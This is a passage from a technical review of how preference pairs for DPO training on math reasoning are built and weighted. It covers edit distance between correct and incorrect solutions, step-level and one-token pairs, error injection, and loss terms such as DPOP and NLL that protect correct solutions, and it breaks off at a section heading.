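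These correlations partly reflect where the answers came from. Two answers from one model tend to be closer than answers from two different models, and answers sampled from the model being trained may suit it better for other reasons. Choosing different pairs from the same pool of answers is a fairer comparison. When Huang and Goyal did this with answers from LLaMA-3.2-1B itself, the average edit distance fell from 434 to 356 tokens and the win rate rose from 22.8% to 24.8%, even though the average reward difference also became smaller. When they did the same for LLaMA-2-7B, the win rate stayed at 22.4%.

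Removing edit distance from the formula for LLaMA-2-7B raised the AlpacaEval win rate to 24.0% but lowered the win rate on Arena-Hard, another chat benchmark, from 16.1% to 14.6%. Removing the reward difference instead, which should leave closeness as the only criterion, gave an AlpacaEval win rate of 14.8%, not far above the untrained model's 12.6%. Closeness alone was not very useful, but it did not make the model worse.

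Copy A would have a very high DCRM. If the reward model preferred the correct answer with probability 1 and the probability difference were 3 nats, the score would be $0.5/(1+3+1) = 0.1$. That is more than a thousand times the average for pairs of LLaMA-3.2-1B's own answers, which was about 0.000075. The chat results can't support a conclusion so far outside their range, especially since the benefit levelled off at higher scores even within it.

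### Contrast in quality

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, studied contrast as a gap in reward scores rather than edit distance. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on general instructions. When they kept the chosen answers the same and widened the gap by changing the rejected ones, the AlpacaEval win rate rose by only 0.8 to 1.4 points. It rose by 7.1 to 8.7 points when they improved the chosen answers and kept the gap roughly constant.

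This complicates the DCRM result, because selecting pairs with a large reward difference also tends to select pairs whose chosen answers are better. The benefit of including the reward difference may come mainly from those better answers.

The larger gap had almost no effect on GSM8K accuracy. Accuracy was 81.2% with the larger gap and 81.3% with the smaller one in one comparison, and 80.5% and 80.8% in the other. But these results show a side effect of training on general instructions and don't test training on correct and incorrect mathematical solutions.

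They also derive the policy that minimises the DPO loss if the chosen and rejected answers come independently from two distributions, $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$:

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \propto \left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

DPO has little to learn when the distributions of chosen and rejected solutions are nearly the same, because their ratio is then close to 1. But the solutions in each pair can be nearly identical even when the distributions are very different. For example, a dataset can pair every correct solution with a one-token corruption of it, yet never use the same text as both chosen and rejected. The distributions then don't overlap, and the signal is strong. Such pairs also break the assumption that chosen and rejected solutions are independent, since each rejected solution is a copy of its chosen one with one token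 changed.

### Close pairs in mathematics

The nearest thing to a controlled mathematical test comes from Yang, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Probability-Consistent Preference Optimization for Enhanced LLM Reasoning*. Their method, PCPO, samples 16 solutions to each problem and separates the correct from the incorrect ones. For each incorrect solution, it keeps the eight correct solutions with the smallest edit distance, or all of them if there are fewer. It then compares the probabilities of the tokens that the two solutions have in common:

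$$s = \frac{1}{|y_l|}\sum_{\text{shared tokens}} \exp\big(-\lvert \log p_w - \log p_l\rvert\big)$$

Here $p_w$ and $p_l$ are the probabilities of a shared token in the chosen and rejected solutions. PCPO uses the pair with the highest score. In about half of the selected pairs, the correct solution was the closest available, and in 95.4% it was among the five closest.

Yang and colleagues tested the pairs separately from their modified loss by training Llama-3-8B-Instruct with ordinary DPO on three selections of pairs from the same pool of problems. IRPO pairs correct with incorrect solutions regardless of similarity. ScPO prefers solutions whose final answer is the most common among the samples. The table gives percent accuracy after two rounds.

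| Pairs | GSM8K | MATH-500 | OlympiadBench | AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 71.3 | 30.8 | 8.1 | 10.0 |
| IRPO | 81.7 | 30.0 | 7.4 | 0 |
| ScPO | 81.3 | 31.6 | 7.0 | 5.0 |
| PCPO | 81.9 | 31.8 | 9.3 | 7.5 |

The PCPO pairs did best on every benchmark, but mostly by small amounts. They beat IRPO by nine problems on MATH-500, and AMC23 has only 40 problems. All three selections improved GSM8K by about ten points. The safest conclusion is that preferring closer pairs did not harm accuracy here.

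PCPO also avoids some of the pairs that should be most harmful. Its score falls when a shared token is less likely after the error than after the correct token, which is the condition for harm in Pal and colleagues' explanation. If each of copy A's twelve suffix tokens has probability 0.9 after the correct product and 0.6 after the error, the pair scores $(4 + 12 \times 0.67)/17 \approx 0.71$. Copy B has only nine matching suffix tokens, but if they are equally likely in both contexts, it scores $13/17 \approx 0.76$. Copy B therefore scores higher despite its larger edit distance. If copy A's suffix is more predictable, with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.95, copy A scores 0.91 and ranks above copy B.

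*Surgical Post-Training* (Lin and Han, 2026) varied the amount of editing more directly. A stronger model corrected Qwen3-8B's wrong solutions with as few changes as possible, and a filter removed pairs in which too many of the corrected solution's tokens were new. The next table gives accuracy in percent.

| Largest share of new tokens | Pairs | AIME24 | AIME25 | AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,998 | 19.3 | 22.0 | 64.0 |
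| 0.6 | about 2,000 | 26.0 | 19.3 | 67.0 |
| 0.6 | about 4,000 | 28.0 | 27.3 | 71.5 |
| No limit | about 4,000 | 27.3 | 22.7 | 64.0 |

With about 4,000 pairs, adding the 0.6 limit improved all three scores. With about 2,000 pairs, tightening the limit to 0.5 lowered two scores and raised one. Scores did not consistently improve with either closer or more distant pairs. The AIME tests have only 30 problems each, and the filter changes which problems remain in the training set. These runs also used a different loss, which separately raises the probability of the correct solution and lowers that of the incorrect one, so they are not direct evidence about DPO.

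### Log-probability and accuracy

The studies that favour close pairs mostly measured win rates or accuracy, while the percentile test measured log-probability. Their results can all be right, because benign displacement does not necessarily reduce accuracy. Yang and colleagues did plot the log-probabilities of chosen responses relative to the reference model, but only to compare losses on the same pairs, so their data does not show whether close pairs cause more displacement than distant ones.

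Accuracy can also stay nearly the same while the training signal deteriorates. When Lin and Han used DPO on their lightly corrected pairs, average mathematics accuracy went from 46.8% to 46.9%, but the chosen solutions stopped gaining probability late in training. A large fall in accuracy does not by itself show that small edits caused it. Xu, Mao and colleagues found that DPO on whole solutions reduced one Qwen2-7B model's accuracy on GSM8K from about 88% to 27%, but they did not vary edit distance.

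No published experiment in arithmetic or logic seems to vary edit distance under DPO while keeping the problems and chosen solutions fixed. Such an experiment could pair each correct solution with a version that has one number changed, like copy A, a version in which the error carries through, like copy B, and an incorrect solution of the same length in different words. It would need to compare the log-probability of the chosen solutions both after equal training and at equal margins, and to measure accuracy on new problems separately.

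## Pairs cut off at the error or built from small edits

Several methods deliberately train on pairs that share a long prefix or differ in only a few tokens, and accuracy usually improves. A shared prefix is therefore unlikely to be harmful in itself. The improvements are weaker evidence about the effect of the text after the error, because most of these methods discard that text, and they also change where the solutions come from and how much supervision the model gets.

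### Step-DPO

Lai, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Step-DPO*, compared single steps instead of whole solutions. They made about 10,000 pairs in three stages:

1. The model solves problems with known answers in numbered steps. Solutions with a wrong final answer go on to the next stage.
2. A person or GPT-4 checks each of these solutions and finds the first incorrect step, which becomes the rejected step.
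3. The model writes several new continuations from the correct steps before the error. The first step of a continuation that reaches the right answer becomes the chosen step.

A continuation can reach the right answer through a wrong step, so people or GPT-4 may have to filter the chosen steps again.

One example problem is to find the smallest positive $x$ for which $x + 4609 \equiv 2104 \pmod{12}$, meaning that the two sides leave the same remainder when divided by 12. The chosen and rejected solutions share three correct steps, which reduce the problem to finding the remainder of −2505. In the chosen step, the model divides by 12, gets a remainder of −9 and adds 12 to reach 3. In the rejected step, it adds multiples of 12 until the result is positive and writes −2505 + 12 · 210 = 30.

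The correct value of that sum is 15, which also leaves a remainder of 3. The rejected method is sound, and only the number 30 is wrong. A pair that differed only in replacing 30 with 15 would isolate the mistake. The actual pair diverges at the first word of the step, which is "Now" in the chosen version and "We" in the rejected one, so the loss also lowers the probability of the correct sentence that explains the method. The edit distance is therefore not small, and DPO can still penalize correct text within the step where the solutions differ.

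Write $s$ for the shared steps, $r_w$ for the correct next step and $r_l$ for the incorrect one. The loss for one pair is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Step-DPO}} = -\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(r_w \mid x, s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(r_w \mid x, s)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(r_l \mid x, s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(r_l \mid x, s)}\right)$$

Ordinary DPO gives exactly this loss for two solutions that begin with $s$ and stop after the disputed step, since the probability of $s$ cancels. Step-DPO therefore changes only the data. (The equivalence assumes that the training code treats the end of the step in the same way in both cases, for example by not adding an end-of-answer token.)

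In the earlier calculation for the pens problem, with a fairly unpredictable suffix and full carry-over, the chosen solution lost $0.04C$ overall from training against copy A. If the solutions stop after "3 × 4 = 12." and "3 × 4 = 14.", only the full stop remains of the suffix, and the chosen solution gains about $0.46C$. The cut also removes "14 − 5 = 9" from copy B, so DPO no longer makes a correct subtraction less likely.

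In 2024, Step-DPO raised the MATH accuracy of supervised fine-tuned Qwen2 models from 61.7% to 64.7% at 72B and from 54.8% to 55.8% at 7B. These scores are outdated, but the comparison with ordinary DPO on 5,000 pairs is still relevant to the mechanism. The table gives the MATH accuracy in percent.

| Model | Before | DPO | Step-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 54.8 | 55.0 | 55.8 |
| Qwen2-72B | 61.7 | 62.5 | 64.1 |

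The test has 5,000 problems, so Step-DPO's lead is 40 problems for the small model and 80 for the large one. Chance could explain a lead of 40 but is less likely to explain a lead of 80.

Lai and colleagues attribute DPO's weaker results to its rejection of correct early steps, but this can be true only if the full solutions in the comparison had different openings. They also found that the margin under ordinary DPO stayed small and levelled off, but the chosen solution could have become more or less likely with such a margin.

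The result also depended on who wrote the chosen step. Qwen2-7B reached 55.1% when GPT-4 corrected the wrong steps and 55.8% when it wrote the chosen steps itself. Lai and colleagues point out that GPT-4's wording has a much lower probability under the reference model, which makes it harder to reinforce. GPT-4's corrections may also have been closer to the rejected steps than fresh samples were, in which case edit distance differed too.

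### One-token pairs in Phi-4

Abdin, Eldan and colleagues (2024), in *Phi-4 Technical Report*, went further and reduced each answer to a single token. The first round of DPO for Phi-4, a Microsoft model with 14 billion parameters, used pivotal token search, which looks for tokens that sharply change the chance of solving a problem.

To estimate the chance of reaching the right answer from a given point in a solution, the model writes many completions from that point, and a program counts how many reach it. For one illustration, Abdin and colleagues drew 529 completions after every token of a GPT-4o solution to a MATH problem. With that many samples, the standard error is at most about two percentage points, small enough to detect the changes of 20 points or more that they highlighted.

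Sampling after every token takes a lot of compute, so the search starts with the whole solution and keeps splitting it into shorter segments. It stops splitting a segment if the chance of success is nearly the same at both ends, or if only one token remains. A single token that changes the chance of success by a large amount is pivotal. The search can miss pivotal tokens when their effects nearly cancel. If one token raises the chance from 0.3 to 0.7 and a later one lowers it to 0.35, the chance changes by only 0.05 across a segment that contains both.

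For each pivotal token, the prompt is the problem and the solution up to that token. The chosen answer is a token that raises the chance of success, and the rejected answer is one that lowers it. Both can come from completions the search has already sampled. Abdin and colleagues used only problems the model solved between 20% and 80% of the time, because very easy and very hard problems have few pivotal tokens.

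This amounts to ordinary DPO on two partial solutions that differ only in their last token, an edit distance of 1. Abdin and colleagues reasoned that comparing the probabilities of later tokens means little once two texts have diverged substantially.

They had a second reason to avoid full solutions. In the GPT-4o illustration, the model wrote "negative" (probability 0.31), which made success likely, and then "(a" (probability 0.12), which put success at risk again. The solution still reached the right answer, so DPO would have strongly reinforced "(a" if this had been the chosen solution. The chosen solution's gradient on a token's logit is proportional to one minus the token's probability, so for "(a" it would be 88% of its maximum.

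Pivotal tokens are often not mistakes. In one algebra example, the chosen token leads to cross-multiplication, and the rejected token leads to multiplying both sides by each denominator in turn. Both methods are valid, but the model carries out cross-multiplication more reliably. DPO on this pair therefore trains the model to choose that method, rather than to correct an error such as writing 14 instead of 12.

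Chosen tokens may also be able to gain more probability than the 12 in the pens problem. At the position of "negative", GPT-4o's most likely token was "product", with probability 0.66. If a pair preferred "negative" to "product" and the hidden state were frozen, the first step would raise the log-probability of "negative" by $1.35C$, compared with $0.5C$ for 12. In total, the log-probability of "negative" could rise by up to 1.17 nats, compared with 0.36 for 12.

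The next table gives scores after supervised fine-tuning alone and after each combination of the two DPO rounds. The second round used about 850,000 pairs of full-length answers, with GPT-4o as the judge.

| Benchmark | Fine-tuning only | Pivotal tokens | Judged answers | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 77.1 | 80.5 | 77.6 | 80.4 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 47.3 | 53.6 | 52.4 | 56.1 |
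| DROP (reading and arithmetic) | 82.8 | 86.1 | 71.8 | 75.5 |
| ArenaHard (chat) | 56.7 | 66.5 | 69.8 | 75.4 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 66.2 | 63.0 | 63.0 | 63.0 |

Nearly all of the improvement on MATH came from the pivotal-token round. This is strong evidence that training on pairs that differ by one token after a long shared prefix does not by itself ruin mathematical ability. It is weaker evidence that one-token pairs are better than longer ones, because the two rounds used different problems, authors and labels. A fairer comparison would have trained on full solutions to the same problems, labelled by the same program.

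Razin and colleagues saw the preferred token's probability collapse in one-token pairs too, so removing the suffix does not always prevent displacement. They trained on a single prompt with a model that already strongly favoured the preferred answer. Phi-4's pairs came from many problems and from positions where the model had sampled both tokens, which may have made a collapse less likely, though benchmark accuracy alone cannot confirm this.

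### Errors injected into correct solutions

In RISE, a method from Xu and colleagues, the model edits each step of its own correct solution by replacing a value, swapping two terms or deleting one. Each edited pair consists of the correct step and its altered copy, with the correct earlier steps in the prompt. As in Step-DPO, the pair omits later steps, but the two versions of the step can still share text after the edit. RISE also uses an ordinary pair of full solutions for each problem, one correct and one incorrect.

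To safeguard correct solutions, Xu and colleagues added an NLL term that directly raises their probability. The term applies only when the chosen text has become less likely than under the reference model. The table shows accuracy in percent with and without each component.

| Training | Qwen2-7B, GSM8K | Qwen2-7B, MATH | Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | Llama-3.1-8B, MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.4 | 52.2 | 84.0 | 48.3 |
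| Full RISE | 88.4 | 59.9 | 87.9 | 51.0 |
| No edited pairs | 88.3 | 58.2 | 86.8 | 49.9 |
| No full-solution pairs | 88.0 | 58.1 | 86.6 | 50.3 |
| No NLL term | 88.2 | 59.4 | 87.4 | 50.7 |

Removing the NLL term lowered scores by only 0.2 to 0.5 points. Even without it, training on both kinds of pair beat training without edited pairs on three of the four scores. If near-identical pairs had badly damaged the model, removing this safeguard should have lowered scores more. However, the full-solution pairs may also have stabilised training, and no run in the table removed both those pairs and the NLL term.

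Xu and colleagues also varied how close an edited step had to be to the original. As they loosened the threshold from 0.01 to 0.2, Qwen2-7B's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 88.5% to 87.7%, while its accuracy on MATH stayed between 59.3% and 59.9%. Training on the closest pairs did no visible harm, though all these runs included the NLL term. The threshold also changes which steps are in the training data, so the runs differ in more than edit distance.

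Qwen2-7B did best with one edited pair per problem and got worse on both benchmarks as the number rose, while Llama-3.1-8B did best with three. Accumulating harm from close pairs could explain Qwen2-7B's decline, but so could overfitting to artificial errors. Llama's solutions also had about three more steps than Qwen's, so its extra pairs were less likely to overlap.

Xu and colleagues had GPT-4o classify the first error in each wrong MATH solution, and its labels agreed with a manual check in 46 of 50 cases. Wrong substitutions and omitted terms became less common after RISE but not after ordinary DPO. These are among the errors that the edits imitate, so training on the small differences does seem to have had its intended effect.

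The transfer to logic was mixed. On ZebraLogic, a set of grid puzzles, Qwen2-7B's accuracy on individual cells rose from 21.5% to 23.2%, while Llama-3.1-8B's fell from 13.5% to 12.0%. Ordinary DPO lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy more, to 8.8%.

RISE's large lead over Step-DPO on 7-billion-parameter models is hard to interpret because the two methods started from different versions of Qwen2-7B. When both started from Qwen2-72B-Instruct, their gains on MATH were similar, at 1.0 point for RISE and 1.4 points for Step-DPO.

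### Random digits

Lahlou and colleagues corrupted digits and used ordinary DPO with no NLL term, so their experiment tests near-identical pairs more directly. In one pair, the correct step "Natalia sold 48/2 = 24 clips in May" became "Natalia sold 32/4 = 19 clips in May".

The first changed number, 48, is copied from the problem. A competent model would rarely miscopy it as 32, so DPO can do little there except make an unlikely token even less likely. Whatever the model learned about arithmetic presumably came from the later numbers in the step, which follow different text in the two versions.

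Training on these pairs still helped. Falcon2-11B solved 54.66% of GSM8K problems before training, 55.43% after supervised fine-tuning and 58.91% after DPO. Mistral-7B went from 38.51% to 39.12% and then to 42.68%. Falcon2-11B also improved from 31.50% to 35.04% on AQuA, a set of multiple-choice algebra problems not in its training data.

Lahlou and colleagues then kept the correct steps and changed the source of the rejected ones. The table gives Falcon2-11B's accuracy on GSM8K after DPO.

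| Rejected step | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| The correct step with random digits | 58.91 |
| A step by Llama-7B with random digits | 56.10 |
| A step by Llama-7B, unaltered | 54.51 |
| A step by Gemma-2B with random digits | 53.68 |

This comparison is close to the experiment missing from the literature on edit distance, since it kept the source of the correct steps and the loss the same. Training on the most similar pairs gave the highest accuracy. But the rejected steps also differed in style and kinds of error, and some of Llama-7B's unaltered steps were probably correct. Lahlou and colleagues did not set out to measure edit distance, and they compared accuracy instead of the log-probability of the correct steps.

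In their main setup, each answer is one step. They also tested a variant in which both answers continue to the end of the solution, with the same correct suffix after the altered step. The rejected answer would then contain the error that Natalia sold 19 clips in May, followed by the correct calculation 48 + 24 = 72. As in copy A, the suffix contradicts the error.

DPO accuracy fell from 58.30% to 57.01%, a loss of about 17 of the 1,319 test problems. The starting figure is slightly lower than the 58.91% in the paper's main results. The drop is consistent with the argument that a contradictory suffix does damage, but it is small enough to be due to chance. Supervised fine-tuning, which uses no rejected answers, lost 0.62 points from a similar change, so longer targets may explain part of the drop. Even with the suffix, DPO did better than supervised fine-tuning.

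DPO accuracy dropped more when Lahlou and colleagues placed three worked examples before each problem during training. It fell to 50.11%, below the untrained model, while supervised fine-tuning improved slightly. The examples were part of the prompt for both steps, so they did not change the edit distance or add a suffix. They should also have made training more like the test, which placed five examples before each question. The token-by-token account does not predict this result, which suggests that overlap is not the only way such training can go wrong.

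### Other explanations for the gains

These experiments differ from the ones that found displacement in ways unrelated to the prefix, such as using a larger $\beta$. Step-DPO and RISE used 0.4 for their smaller models and 0.5 for their largest, and Lahlou and colleagues used 0.2. At these values, a preference probability of 0.9 requires a margin of about 5.5, 4.4 and 11 nats respectively, compared with 22 at the common setting of 0.1.

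For copy A, raising $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.4 greatly shortens the period in which DPO keeps pushing without improving the multiplication. At $\beta = 0.4$, the push has fallen to 20% of its initial strength by the time the probability of 14 reaches about 0.001. At $\beta = 0.1$, it doesn't fall that far until the probability is below one in ten billion. The close pairs might have done more damage with a smaller $\beta$.

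The methods that changed the format of the pairs also improved the supervision. Step-DPO relies on people or GPT-4 to find the error, and pivotal token search draws many samples for each token it labels. Knowing only that a whole solution has a wrong final answer gives much less information. *Step-Controlled DPO* also controls where the rejected solution starts to go wrong, but it keeps the text after that point. Its results alone can't isolate the effect of that text either, since they come from other models and other data.

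### From fixed pairs to resets

Since 2024, researchers have tried to find the branching point without using a stronger model. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes several methods. MCTS-DPO explores a tree of possible steps and pairs steps that have high estimated values with steps that have low ones. CausalFlow, built for agents that carry out long tasks, alters individual steps to find the one that caused a failure, then pairs that step with a correction that has passed a check.

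*GPO* (2025) branches from a critical step and gives some theory for doing so. The theory assumes that the reference model generates the shared prefix and both next steps, and that the label depends on each step's advantage, which is how much better it does than the average next step. Minimising the DPO loss then gives the same policy as supervised training that weights a step with advantage $A$ by $e^{A/\beta}$.

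For example, suppose two equally likely next steps lead to the right answer 75% and 25% of the time. Their advantages are 0.25 and −0.25. With $\beta = 0.5$, the optimal probability of the better step is 73%, and with $\beta = 0.1$ it is over 99%. The better step gains probability in both cases, so branching from a common prefix does not make displacement, where the preferred response loses probability, part of the optimal solution. The theorem doesn't describe how training reaches this optimum, though, and a finite set of pairs with fixed labels has no such optimum at which training would stop. In experiments, DPO on pairs that branch this way beat ordinary DPO on all seven reported scores, by 1.05 to 6.67 points.

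By 2026, some of this work had moved from fixed pairs to reinforcement learning. A common method, GRPO, has the model write a group of solutions to the same problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. But it gives every token in a solution the same credit, so a correct opening in a failed attempt gets the same penalty as the error.

*Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* adds a second group of continuations that start partway through a failed attempt. In its main method, SRPO, the model itself identifies the first wrong step and generates several new continuations from just before it. Only the tokens after that point contribute to the update. A simpler version, RRPO, restarts from a random step.

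This is the idea behind Step-DPO with a few changes. The model finds the error instead of GPT-4, the continuations come from the current model instead of a fixed dataset, and each runs to a final answer. The update still includes the suffix, but the model wrote it to continue its own earlier text, so it should not contradict that text the way copy A's suffix contradicts the inserted error.

The paper also analyses an idealised version with a perfect test for whether a better step is available. If one is available at a fraction $p$ of the points the model reaches, the test reduces the samples needed by a factor of about $1/p^2$ and increases the guaranteed improvement per round by a factor of about $1/p$. At $p = 0.1$, that is about a hundredth of the samples and ten times the improvement. Real models make mistakes when locating errors, and restarts from a correct prefix led to a right answer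 nearly twice as often as restarts from a prefix that already contained an error. Even so, SRPO outperformed GRPO on a suite of ten reasoning benchmarks, and it learned two to three times faster than GRPO or RRPO on coding problems.

Li and colleagues, who also measured shared openings on AIME-25, developed hindsight self-distillation (HSD), which needs no explicit search for the error. The same model acts as both teacher and student. The teacher reads a successful solution from the same group and then predicts each token of a failed attempt, while the student predicts the same tokens without seeing the successful solution. Training moves the student's predictions towards the teacher's.

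The two sets of predictions are almost the same on the shared prefix. They differ sharply at the divergence point, where the teacher has access to the successful solution's continuation, and the difference fades over the next 10 to 15 tokens. DPO's direct signal follows a similar pattern up to the divergence point but does not fade this way over later tokens. Giving the teacher only the final answer works much less well. On AIME, where answers are whole numbers of at most three digits, this changed its log-probabilities by an average of only 0.039 nats per token.

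Li and colleagues derive what an ideal teacher would predict. If $V(h)$ is the chance of eventually reaching the right answer from the text $h$, the ideal probability of the next token $y$ is

$$\pi^{+}(y \mid h) = \pi(y \mid h)\,\frac{V(hy)}{V(h)}$$

where $hy$ is the text with $y$ added. This depends on the same chances of success that pivotal token search estimates by sampling. In the pens problem, suppose the model gives 12, 14 and 13 probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and succeeds 95% of the time after 12 but only 5% of the time after the others. The ideal probabilities are then about 0.98 for 12 and 0.015 for 14.

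Reaching these targets takes a margin of about 2.9 nats. An ideal teacher would then stop pushing until the model's chances of success changed, whereas DPO at $\beta = 0.1$ would still push with about 86% of its initial strength. HSD's teacher only approximates the ideal one, but it too provides a finite target at each stage of training, unlike a fixed DPO pair.

The method needs at least one success and one failure on the same problem. When the model makes eight attempts per problem, the share of attempts that fail in a group with at least one success is highest if the model solves about a quarter of its attempts. Qwen3-8B solved about 22% on AIME, where HSD's gains were largest, at more than five points over GRPO for both the 8-billion- and 32-billion-parameter models. The gains were minimal on HumanEval+, a set of programming problems that Qwen3-8B solved about 80% of the time.

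## Losses that protect the correct solution

Another remedy is to keep the pairs and change the loss. The DPO loss depends only on the margin between the chosen and rejected solutions, so most fixes add a term that depends on the chosen solution's log-probability. These terms raise that log-probability, and one of them clearly improves performance in mathematics. They differ in when they apply and in whether they apply to the whole solution or to single tokens.

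### The DPO-Positive penalty

Pal and colleagues designed DPO-Positive (DPOP) for pairs with a small edit distance. Write $r_w$ for the change in the chosen solution's log-probability since the reference model. In the form given by Yuan and colleagues, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPOP}} = -\log\sigma(u), \qquad u = \beta m - \lambda\max(0,\,-r_w)$$

The penalty is zero as long as the chosen solution is at least as likely as under the reference model ($r_w \ge 0$), and the loss is then ordinary DPO. Training starts at $r_w = 0$, so the first step is always an ordinary DPO step, and the penalty takes effect only after the chosen solution's probability has fallen below its reference value.

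Yuan and colleagues used $\beta = 0.1$ for DPO and $\lambda = 50$ for the penalty, so a fall of 0.1 nats in the chosen log-probability raises the loss as much as losing 50 nats of margin would. A pair with a margin of 22 nats normally has a weight of only 0.10, but the same fall would raise it to 0.94.

While the penalty is on, one step changes the parameters by

$$\Delta\theta = \eta\,\sigma(-u)\,\big[(\beta+\lambda)\,g_w - \beta\,g_l\big]$$

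The chosen gradient has a weight of 50.1 and the rejected gradient 0.1, a ratio of 501 to 1, so the step is in effect supervised training on the correct solution. To first order, the chosen solution gains probability unless the rejected gradient is more than 501 times as long as the chosen one. If $\beta$ also multiplied the penalty, the ratio would be $1+\lambda = 51$, so values of $\lambda$ can be compared only between formulas that place it the same way.

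This also keeps copy A's suffix from losing probability, at least while the penalty is on. In the earlier example, a suffix token started to lose probability once carry-over passed a quarter. That threshold is now 501 times higher, about 125, which carry-over cannot reach because its maximum is 1.

The two-parameter example, with $g_w = (2, 0)$ and $g_l = (3, 1)$, shows the cost. Let $C = \eta\beta\sigma(-u)$, as before.

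| Step | Chosen solution | Rejected solution | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty off | −2C | −4C | +2C |
| Penalty on | +1998C | +2996C | −998C |

The penalised step raises the log-probability of the incorrect solution even more than that of the correct one, because their gradients point in similar directions. If the steps are small enough, training will stay near the switching point, with about one penalised step for every 999 ordinary ones. The correct solution's log-probability then stays level, and the margin grows by $C$ per step on average, half as fast as under DPO.

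Yuan and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on summaries with nine losses. The chosen log-probability rose consistently under DPOP and under the three losses with an always-active supervised term. It may have risen instead of hovering at its starting level because penalised steps in real training are large enough to overshoot that level. The rejected log-probability still tended to rise and fall with the chosen one, as in the example.

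### The penalty and the shared prefix

The shared prefix's gradient $p$ cancels in DPO, but the penalty applies only to the chosen solution, so its share of $p$ remains. With $a$ and $b$ again standing for the gradients of the rest of the chosen and rejected solutions, the bracket in the last formula becomes

$$\lambda\,p + (\beta+\lambda)\,a - \beta\,b$$

A model that starts the pens problem with "3 × 4" only 30% of the time would therefore be trained directly to multiply more often, but only while the correct solution as a whole is less likely than under the reference model. If the later tokens gain enough probability, the penalty stays off and the choice of method gets no direct training, even if "3 × 4" is still unlikely.

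### Losses that the switch can miss

Whether the penalty switches on depends on the sum of the log-probability changes at all tokens, so a large gain at one token can offset losses at others. Suppose the model initially gives 12 a probability of only 0.2 after "3 × 4 =". Training raises this to 0.99, a gain of 1.6 nats. The probability of the second 12, at the start of the subtraction, can then fall from 0.9 to 0.18 before the penalty switches on. The model would still write the full correct solution about as often as before, but its usual mistake would now be in the second line instead of the first.

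The problem is worse if the gain comes from wording. A model may learn to write "The answer is" instead of "So the answer is", which can add a nat or two to the chosen log-probability without making a correct answer more likely. An equal loss of log-probability on a number would then reduce accuracy, but the penalty would still be zero. The solution can also lose any probability it gained earlier in training without triggering the penalty.

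### An NLL term that is always on

The simpler option is to add a negative log-likelihood (NLL) term with no switch. Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, used

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \alpha\,\frac{\log\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{|y_w|}$$

where $|y_w|$ is the number of tokens in the chosen solution. This is ordinary supervised training on the chosen solution, added to DPO. It too reaches the shared prefix, and does so at every step.

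The NLL term is outside the sigmoid, so it does not fade as the margin grows. The chosen gradient's weight relative to the rejected gradient's is

$$1 + \frac{\alpha}{|y_w|\,\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)}$$

which increases during training if the margin grows. The table compares this ratio across losses, with $\beta = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 1$.

| Loss | Ratio at a margin of 0 | Ratio at a margin of 22 nats |
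|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1 | 1 |
| DPO + NLL, 200-token solution | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| DPO + NLL, 17-token solution | 2.2 | 6.9 |
| DPO + NLL, not divided by length | 21 | 101 |
| DPOP, penalty on | 501 | 501 |

Dividing by length weakens the NLL term for long solutions. In the two-parameter example, the chosen solution gains probability only if the ratio is above 1.5. A 17-token solution would meet this condition from the start, but a 200-token solution would keep losing probability until the margin reached about 22 nats. An NLL term therefore doesn't guarantee that the correct solution becomes more likely. The outcome depends on $\alpha$, the length and how closely the two gradients align.

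### Mathematics with and without the NLL term

Pang and colleagues made the most relevant comparison by training on the same pairs with and without the term. Llama-2-70B-chat wrote 30 solutions to each GSM8K training problem, and a program sorted them by final answer. Ten pairs per problem gave 55,000 to 60,000 pairs. They used a similar procedure for MATH and for ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. The next table gives accuracy in percent after one round. The scores are low by current standards, but the differences between losses are still informative.

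| Training | GSM8K | MATH | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6 | 12.5 | 77.8 |
| Supervised, on chosen solutions | 65.2 | 16.8 | 79.8 |
| DPO | 61.8 | 12.4 | 82.8 |
| Supervised, then DPO | 60.3 | 10.5 | 83.5 |
| DPO + NLL | 73.1 | 17.7 | 84.8 |

Adding the term improved accuracy by 11.3 points on GSM8K and by 5.3 points on MATH (about 265 of its 5,000 test problems). Both gains are far too large to be due to chance. Supervised training before DPO was not a substitute for the term, because DPO then undid the training's benefit on both benchmarks.

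The benefit of combining the two terms varies by task. On MATH, supervised training alone reached 16.8%, and adding DPO improved this by less than a point. On GSM8K, the combination beat supervised training by 7.9 points. Pang and colleagues suggest that the combination helps because supervised training on correct solutions also raised the log-probability of incorrect ones to almost the same level. The combined loss raised the log-probability of correct solutions and lowered that of incorrect ones.

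The log-probabilities only partly fit the displacement explanation. On GSM8K, the chosen solutions became less likely under DPO, especially after supervised training, and more likely with the NLL term. On MATH, their likelihood rose slightly under DPO but accuracy still didn't improve, so preventing displacement can't be the whole explanation there. The NLL term may help simply because it adds more training on correct solutions.

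*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, which recommends giving both terms equal weight, suggests another explanation for the benefit. The chosen solution may be so unlike the model's own writing that raising its probability doesn't teach the model to reason similarly. This explanation doesn't fit the experiment, because the model wrote most of the chosen solutions itself. In fact, Pang and colleagues say it is unclear whether the term is necessary when the solutions come from other models.

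Their pairs were also independent attempts that nobody had matched for edit distance, and many probably diverged early. The closest evidence for near-copies comes from RISE, which used an NLL term that switches on under a condition like DPOP's. Removing the term lowered its scores by at most half a point.

### Filtering pairs instead of adding a term

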